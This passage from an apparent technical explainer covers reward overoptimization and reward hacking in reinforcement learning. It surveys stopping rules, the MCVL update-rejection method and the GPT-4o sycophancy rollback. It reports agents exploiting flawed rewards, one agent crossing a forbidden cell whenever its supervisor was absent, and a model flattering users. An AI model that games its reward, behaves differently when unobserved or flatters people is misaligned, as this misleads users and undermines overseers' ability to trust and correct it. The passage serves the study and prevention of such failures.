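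$$\frac{\text{gain in learned reward}}{\text{distance moved}}<\sin\theta\times\lVert R\rVert$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the gain per unit of distance when moving straight along the learned reward. With $\theta=30°$, training stops when progress falls below half of that maximum. (The paper's pseudocode prints this inequality the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial tasks with up to a few hundred states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. But the rule also stopped many runs that would have gone on improving, because it is designed to prevent a fall in every reward within the angle $\theta$, not only the true one. The average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the task.

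The 19.3% figure counts falls from a peak, and training started from random behaviour, so these were cases of overoptimization. A competent policy that never takes certain actions is already on a face of the solid, where an initial improvement is no longer guaranteed, so its true reward can fall from the first update. The rule may then be to not train at all, which is safe but does not improve the policy.

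Using the rule on a real robot or language model would require estimating occupancy measures over an enormous number of states. It also requires a reliable value for $\theta$, because the guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with expert judgments of the true reward, but developers who can obtain those judgments could also use them to test checkpoints directly.

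### KL budgets, held-out judges and trusted tests

In practice, developers choose between three simpler stopping rules. The one that takes the least work is a KL budget, which ends training when the policy reaches a set KL divergence from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that true performance peaked at a consistent KL divergence when they kept the same algorithm and reward model, so a budget can work once someone has measured the peak for that setup. They warn against carrying a budget from one algorithm to another, and note that a tiny, targeted change to the policy can greatly alter its behaviour within a small budget.

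Continuing to train a policy while holding it at a fixed KL divergence is riskier than stopping when it reaches that divergence. In a simple model that Kwa and colleagues describe, a policy that has reached its KL limit can still raise its score by making its exploits more extreme. It stays within the limit by exploiting the reward less often or by letting the quality of its other responses fall.

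A KL budget can also end training too soon. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained policies against a reward model designed to score unfamiliar responses cautiously. One policy trained without a KL penalty moved far from its starting point and still performed well when compared with human-written responses.

The second rule uses a held-out judge, a model that scores the policy but does not train it. *Rubric Dropout* does this every 20 steps, grading each response with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A widening gap between the two scores is the warning sign. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount doesn't change the trend in the gap, but an error that grows as the policy changes distorts it. If both judges share such an error, the gap may never widen.

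The evidence for held-out scoring is encouraging, but its usefulness depends on what the scorer measures. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy against a weak judge, its HealthBench score peaked at about step 200, which would have been a signal to stop. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and its scores did not reflect the fall in overall quality that judges found when they graded without a rubric.

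*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stops training when a detector finds too many outlying responses. On Llama2-7B, this gave better results than a standard reward model with a KL penalty. GPT-4 both judged the results and classified which responses were exploits, so the finding relies heavily on one model's judgments.

The third rule uses a trusted evaluation to decide when to stop. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ending a run after two consecutive falls in the evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. The paper compares this rule with others on simulated training curves, some of which peaked and declined while others stayed healthy.

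| Stopping rule | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point in training | 100% | 64.5% |

The ranking is plausible, because training loss levels off in both good and bad runs. But the 1.5% figure depends on evaluation scores having little noise and healthy curves continuing to rise. If a policy's true success rate never changes and its ten measured scores vary only by chance, the scores will fall twice in a row at least once about 77% of the time, assuming no ties. With 20 robot trials per checkpoint, the rule would stop many harmless runs.

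Developers can detect overoptimization by comparing each checkpoint with the one before, but to detect a regression they need to compare each checkpoint with the initial policy, using enough trials to trust the result.

Trusted evaluation is the only one of the three rules that measures what the developers want, but it takes the most robot time. Testing ten checkpoints with 196 trials each takes 1,960 trials, or about 65 hours at two minutes per trial. A reasonable compromise is to monitor the KL divergence and a held-out judge continuously, run small trusted tests at fixed intervals, and save the large test for any checkpoint that looks worse or that somebody intends to deploy. The small tests need a fixed schedule because an exploit may not show up in the KL divergence or the judge's scores.

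### Rejecting harmful updates before they happen

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents MCVL, a method that examines individual steps of experience before the policy learns from them, to try to predict the damage they would do. A monitoring system, by contrast, reacts after the policy has changed.

The method first trains a reward model and a critic on data that contains no exploits. When a new step earns a reward that differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, the method makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new step and one without it, for up to several thousand updates. It then runs both copies and scores the results with the reward model and critic, which are held fixed. If the copy trained with the new step scores lower, the method discards that step and restarts the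 episode.

The method needs a long forecast. When Opryshko and colleagues looked ahead by only one update, it did not reliably prevent exploits, because a single update barely changes behaviour. By the time the behaviour does change, the critic already assigns the exploit a high value.

MCVL was tested on four small grid games and three simulated control tasks, each with a planted flaw in the reward. In one task, a robot arm could earn a large bonus by holding its tip in a certain spot. Agents trained the ordinary way learned to exploit the flaws, whereas agents trained with MCVL performed close to agents trained on the true reward in all seven tasks.

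One of the comparisons was a frozen policy, which stopped learning after pretraining. It did substantially worse than MCVL on the three control tasks, so keeping the initial policy would have sacrificed performance there. But pretraining on those tasks used random actions, which left the initial policies with a lot to learn. A frozen policy that already succeeded 90% of the time would be much harder to improve on.

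Freezing the reward model after pretraining explains much of the success. Opryshko and colleagues also tested this simpler defence on its own, training the policy on the frozen model's predictions without forecasting. It matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in one game, where the agent could cross a forbidden cell whenever its supervisor was absent, while MCVL continued to avoid the cell.

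The formal guarantee also applies only to individual steps. If the evaluator's estimate of a policy's performance is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, accepting a step lowers true performance by at most $2\epsilon$ compared with the copy that did not learn from it. The guarantee does not compare the policy with its starting point, so small losses could add up. Forecasting also made training on the control tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

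For a robot with a biased success detector, the hardest requirement to meet is clean data. A competent policy's attempts already include some false positives. If these go into pretraining, the evaluator learns to rate them highly, and MCVL will accept more of them.

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, address that problem with real outcomes. They use a reward model that scores imagined videos of recorded robot movements to choose which movements a policy should imitate. A second model estimates the risk that a score is inflated, based on training cases where the imagined score was too high compared with the real outcome. A new movement replaces the existing one only if its predicted advantage is large and this risk is low. Average success in simulation was 76.25%, compared with 73.25% for imitating the existing movements, and the risk check accounted for 1.47 points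 of the gain. The method uses imitation instead of reinforcement learning, but keeping the old behaviour when the evidence is doubtful would suit a competent policy with either method.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A regression can get through several layers of testing, as one did in an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025, and later rolled back. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

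The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, gives a shorter explanation: the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

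Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI's trials of this kind rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If users tend to approve of flattery, a more flattering model will score well on both the reward and the trial. The testers' impressions were more independent of the reward, although nobody had quantified them.

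By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could roll back because it had a working earlier model ready.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, could block a release even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for some updates.

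The regression was in behaviour, and OpenAI reported no loss of skill at mathematics, coding or any other measured task. Its account of the cause is an early assessment, since it did not publish a second training run without the new reward. The case is therefore stronger support for the advice about monitoring than for any particular explanation.

### Finding the cause and choosing a response

Once a trusted test confirms a regression, the first step is to restore the initial policy, and the second is to examine existing data. Developers can label a sample of the damaged policy's attempts to check whether the failures earned high rewards, and compare the critic's predictions with the rewards that followed. They can also start the damaged policy at later stages of the task to see whether it still has its old skills there.

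These checks suggest a cause, which repeated runs that each change one component can then test.

| Change | If the regression disappears | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the learned reward with the trusted outcome | The damage required the learned reward's errors | Label the failures that scored well, correct or retrain the reward, and repeat the audit |
| Warm up the critic on the initial policy's fresh attempts, or use an algorithm without one | The damage required the critic's errors | Keep the warm-up, and check predictions against collected rewards during training |
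| Replay confirmed successes from every stage of the task | The policy probably needed practice it was not getting | Keep the replay or another retention loss, and test each stage separately |

Replay holds the policy near its old behaviour, so it can reduce damage from a bad reward or critic as well as from forgetting. A smaller regression with replay therefore suggests forgetting only if the direct test also found that the old skill had gone.

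Each run needs enough trials, and preferably several random seeds, because a regression that disappears in one repetition may have been due to chance. If no single change removes the regression, two faults may each be enough to cause it, in which case developers will have to change both together.

More than one change may prevent the regression. For instance, if false successes end attempts early, either correcting the reward or adding replay could work. Correcting the reward should then come first, because with replay alone the policy would still earn more by stopping early.
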